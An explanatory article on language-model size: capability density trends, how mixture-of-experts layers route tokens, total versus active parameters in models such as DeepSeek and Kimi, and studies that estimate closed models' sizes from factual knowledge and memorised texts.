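The smallest model that can reach a given test score has also shrunk. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index for models that scored above 60% on MMLU. The smallest in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM, and the smallest in 2024 had 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

The starting point is almost certainly too high, because Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold, which means the size needed halved about every six months rather than every three and a half.

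*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general measure called capability density. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the number it actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers trained a series of small reference models to estimate the size needed to match each model. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched or beat it with about a third of the parameters.

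The exact rate is uncertain. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the sizes for larger models are extrapolations, and other benchmarks would give a different rate. The method also assumes that reference models train on one trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion therefore looks denser partly because its developer used more compute to train it, so the trend reflects longer training as well as better methods.

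Xiao and colleagues also found that distilled models, and models made by pruning (deleting some of a larger model's parameters), were usually less dense than the originals, meaning they lost more capability than their smaller size alone would explain. Distillation can still be worthwhile for a developer who cares more about running costs than density.

The gains do not appear to extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A tenfold increase in size went with about 15 points more accuracy. Newer models apparently reason better than older ones of the same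 size but do not store more facts, so size still indicates how much a model knows even though it has become a poor guide to how well it reasons.

### Larger models still do better, other things being equal

None of this means that a smaller model is better in itself. In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss if the amount of data stays the same. Meta's Llama 3 family comes close to a direct test, because Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens with much the same methods. These scores are for the versions that Meta trained further to follow instructions:

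| Test | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% |

The larger model does better in every comparison, but the 405-billion-parameter model took more than 50 times as much compute to train as the smallest one, and it needs about 50 times as much to process each token. The second increase in size also brought much smaller gains than the first. But the table may understate the benefit of size, because Meta used the largest model to improve the two smaller ones.

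## Mixture-of-experts models and sizes that companies do not publish

Mixture-of-experts models can have far more parameters than dense models without needing much more computation per token, because they use only a few of their parameters at a time. All the record holders since 2021 are mixture-of-experts models, so a model's height on the chart no longer indicates how much computation it does. Many of the most capable models are missing from the chart because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

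### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In GPT-3, every layer has one feed-forward part, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts side by side in some or all of its layers. These are the experts, and each has its own weights. A small table of weights called the router chooses which experts process each token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe the steps:

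1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by its own weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An expert's weight is e^score, divided by the sum of e^score over all the experts.
3. It selects the few experts with the highest weights.
4. Each selected expert processes the token. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's weight and adds the results.

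If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses the top two, its output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. The other two are not used for this token, though they may process the next one.

Switch Transformer uses only the top expert. Google researchers had conjectured in 2017 that a router could not learn without comparing at least two experts, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. The layer still multiplies that expert's output by a weight the router assigns, so training can adjust the router based on how small changes in the weight affect the model's error.

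A router might also send most tokens to the same few experts and leave the rest idle. To discourage this, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.01 × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, and P is the average weight that the router gives it. With 128 experts and an even spread, the penalty is 0.01. If one expert got every token with full weight, the penalty would be 1.28. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond that limit skip the layer. This usually happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

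### What the extra parameters add

Fedus and colleagues compared Switch Transformers with T5-Base, a dense Google model. All the models in the table do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token.

| Model | Experts per sparse layer | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | None (dense) | 223 million | 1.636 |
| Switch-Base | 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| Switch-Base | 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
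| Switch-Base | 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| Switch-Base | 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| Switch-Base | 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

The version with 64 experts took 60,000 training steps and one-seventh of the time to match the performance T5-Base reached in 450,000 steps. Switch-Base also trained 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, a dense model that does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

The extra parameters clearly help, but much less than one would expect from their number. The last doubling, from 7.4 to 14.7 billion parameters, lowered the loss by only 0.005. On a parameter chart, the largest Switch-Base would appear 66 times the size of T5-Base, although the two use about the same amount of compute per token.

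According to the reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot AI also found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss at fixed compute, so it gave its Kimi K2 model 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Both models use eight experts per token.

The benefit depends on having enough fresh training text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models with the same number of active parameters but different totals, such as a dense model with 1 billion parameters and a sparse one with 8.5 billion. When training repeats the same data, the sparse models overfit more, which means they learn the particular examples too closely and do worse on new text.

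### Total and active parameters in current models

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
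| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The DeepSeek figures match those for V3.2, a later version of V3, in the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Kimi K2 figures come from Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025).

The name of Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, suggests eight models of 7 billion parameters, or 56 billion in all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the total as 47 billion, because only the feed-forward parts come in eight copies. Each token uses two of the eight experts, so the two published counts are enough to work out the size of each part:

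shared parts + 8 experts = 47 billion

shared parts + 2 experts = 13 billion

Six experts therefore have 34 billion parameters, or about 5.7 billion each, which leaves 1.7 billion for the parts that every token uses.

Kimi K3 has far more experts, and they are much smaller. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts in each of 92 layers, with 16 selected per token. If each expert has the usual three tables of weights, the dimensions on the card imply 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. Then:

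all experts: 92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.72 trillion

selected experts: 92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion

Nearly all of the 2.8 trillion parameters are in the experts, and each token uses less than 2% of them. The remaining active parameters, about 55 billion, are in parts that every token uses, including attention and two shared experts in each layer.

These shared parts are easy to overlook. Before Moonshot AI published the active count, the newsletter article *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, less than half the real figure. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives the same number, but that calculation treats the whole model as selectable experts.

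The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers do not all count active parameters the same way. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two active counts for one model, 8 billion and 16 billion, next to 552 billion "backbone" parameters.

### How sparse models distort the chart

For sparse models the chart plots total parameters, whereas Epoch AI's compute estimates use active ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

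6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the parameter chart's figure of 671 billion in the same formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

Sparse and dense models can therefore rank in a different order on the two charts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, but Meta used more than ten times as much compute to train its model. Even among sparse models, the one with more parameters may not have used more training compute. Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3.

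A chart of active parameters would not show the growth since 2020. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 would be below GPT-3, and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be above all three.

### Which count is the better measure

The better count depends on the question. Active parameters determine most of the arithmetic per token, and so the computation needed for training. Leaving aside the work of comparing tokens with one another, Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations to process a token, while GPT-3 needs 350 billion.

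Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, because the next token may require any of the experts. Kimi K3 stores its weights in four bits each, or half a byte, so they take up at least 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more processors.

The cost of serving users falls between what the active and total parameter counts would suggest. Epoch AI illustrated this with GPT-4, assuming it has 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of them active. If a company processes many tokens at once and speed does not matter, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and GPT-4 costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. Generating text quickly requires smaller batches spread over more processors. Most of the time then goes to reading weights from memory and moving data between processors, and GPT-4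 behaves more like a dense model with 950 billion parameters.

Epoch AI estimates, as a rule of thumb, that for fast generation with short inputs, a model using one in eight of its experts costs as much to run as a dense model half its total size. If the model uses one in four, the equivalent dense model is 65% of its total size. Epoch AI based the rule on models with 8 or 16 experts, so it may not hold for Kimi K3, which uses one in 56.

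Knowledge seems to track total parameters more closely than active ones. In the Switch Transformer experiments, the sparse counterpart of T5-Base answered 30.7% of a set of trivia questions from memory, against 24.5% for T5-Base, but did slightly worse on a set of difficult science questions. Across 41 open sparse models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This gap probably overstates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation. In the study's first version, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.5 for total parameters and 1.7 for active ones.

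*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers limited independent evidence from tests of how well a simple classifier can detect truth from a model's internal activity. The two sparse models with dense relatives for comparison behaved like dense models somewhat smaller than their total parameter count but much larger than their active parameter count.

But a higher total parameter count doesn't guarantee more knowledge either. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, after training on more diverse data, is comparable to V4-Pro in world knowledge with about a third of the parameters. The comparison relies on DeepSeek's own tests, which may contain fewer obscure facts than the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

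### Models with no published size

OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. Other leading companies also stopped giving parameter counts for their main models. Developers who release a model's weights cannot hide its parameter count, so the recent part of the chart shows mostly open-weight models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests that companies may have a commercial reason for secrecy, since knowing a model's size would help outsiders work out what it costs to run.

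The usual figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, is an outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI says its estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on secondhand reporting and gives it as an example of a speculative entry. The chart evidently did not include the 1.8 trillion figure in January 2025, when its maximum was 1.6 trillion.

Leaks and rivals' remarks about a model's size are weak evidence, because outsiders usually cannot trace a leaked number to its source, competitors may be guessing, and repetition can make one claim look like several. Even when a developer has published the total parameter count and the number of experts, a reasonable guess at the active parameters can be far off, as it was for Kimi K3. Estimates from price and speed are better grounded, but they depend on guesses about costs and profit margins. Two studies from 2026 try to avoid those guesses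 by measuring what a model has memorised.

### Estimating size from factual knowledge

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* starts from the idea that a model has to store obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened, because it cannot work them out. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that stores a larger number of obscure facts probably has more parameters.

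Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, with help from a language model and public databases, and tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. When Li predicted each open model's size using only the other models, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

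The first version of the study, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. An independent reanalysis soon found two serious problems:

- **Scoring.** Li subtracted points for wrong answers. The paper said that a model's score on a level could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often. It made the fitted line flatter, so each extra point of accuracy at the top implied a much larger model.
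- **Faulty questions.** The reanalysis flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers or places had the same name.

Correcting both problems greatly reduced the estimates:

| Model | First version | Corrected estimate | 90% range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 0.23 to 7.6 trillion |
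| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.20 to 6.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 (actual size 1.04 trillion) | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion | 0.12 to 3.9 trillion |

The row for Kimi K2.5 is the most informative because that model's size is public. The first version's estimate was three times too large, and the correction's was about a third too small. The correction also fitted the open models less well, so it is not clearly a better estimator. It put GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters, a figure presented as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a confident estimate. Li then tried other combinations of penalty, floor and reference models, and got estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

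The central findings did survive the reanalysis: larger models know more obscure facts, and total parameters predict this better than active ones.

Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives ranges. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range is probably too narrow, because only two sizes of reference model, about 1 and 1.6 trillion, determine the top of the line. Accuracy on the line rises by about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, so a score five points higher doubles the estimate.

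Refusals can easily cause a difference of that size. The method puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 240 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing to answer more often, which the method counts as not knowing. Estimates for models that refuse a lot are better read as lower bounds.

### Lower bounds from memorised texts

Nikolić tries to estimate only a model's minimum size. He gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how much a model can memorise. He tested the method on 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. It predicted each model's size to within a factor of two when he left that model out of the fit.

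Sparse models use only part of their parameters for each prediction, so their scores tend to understate their total size. Nikolić sets a sparse model's minimum size at half the size that the dense models' curve implies or the size of the largest dense model it clearly beats, whichever is higher.

He reports that the minimum was valid for all 16 open sparse models he tested, but one case looks wrong. He gives WizardLM-2 8x22B a size of 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22, and a minimum of 151 billion. That model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 140 billion parameters according to Epoch AI, so the minimum is higher than the real size. The minimums for the other 15 models are valid, at between 11% and 60% of the true count.

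For closed models, the method gives minimums of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The largest dense reference model has 405 billion parameters, which limits how high these minimums can go. Both are compatible with Li's ranges but barely narrow them. Li's range for GPT-5.4 runs from 334 billion to 3.4 trillion, about one step on the chart's logarithmic axis.
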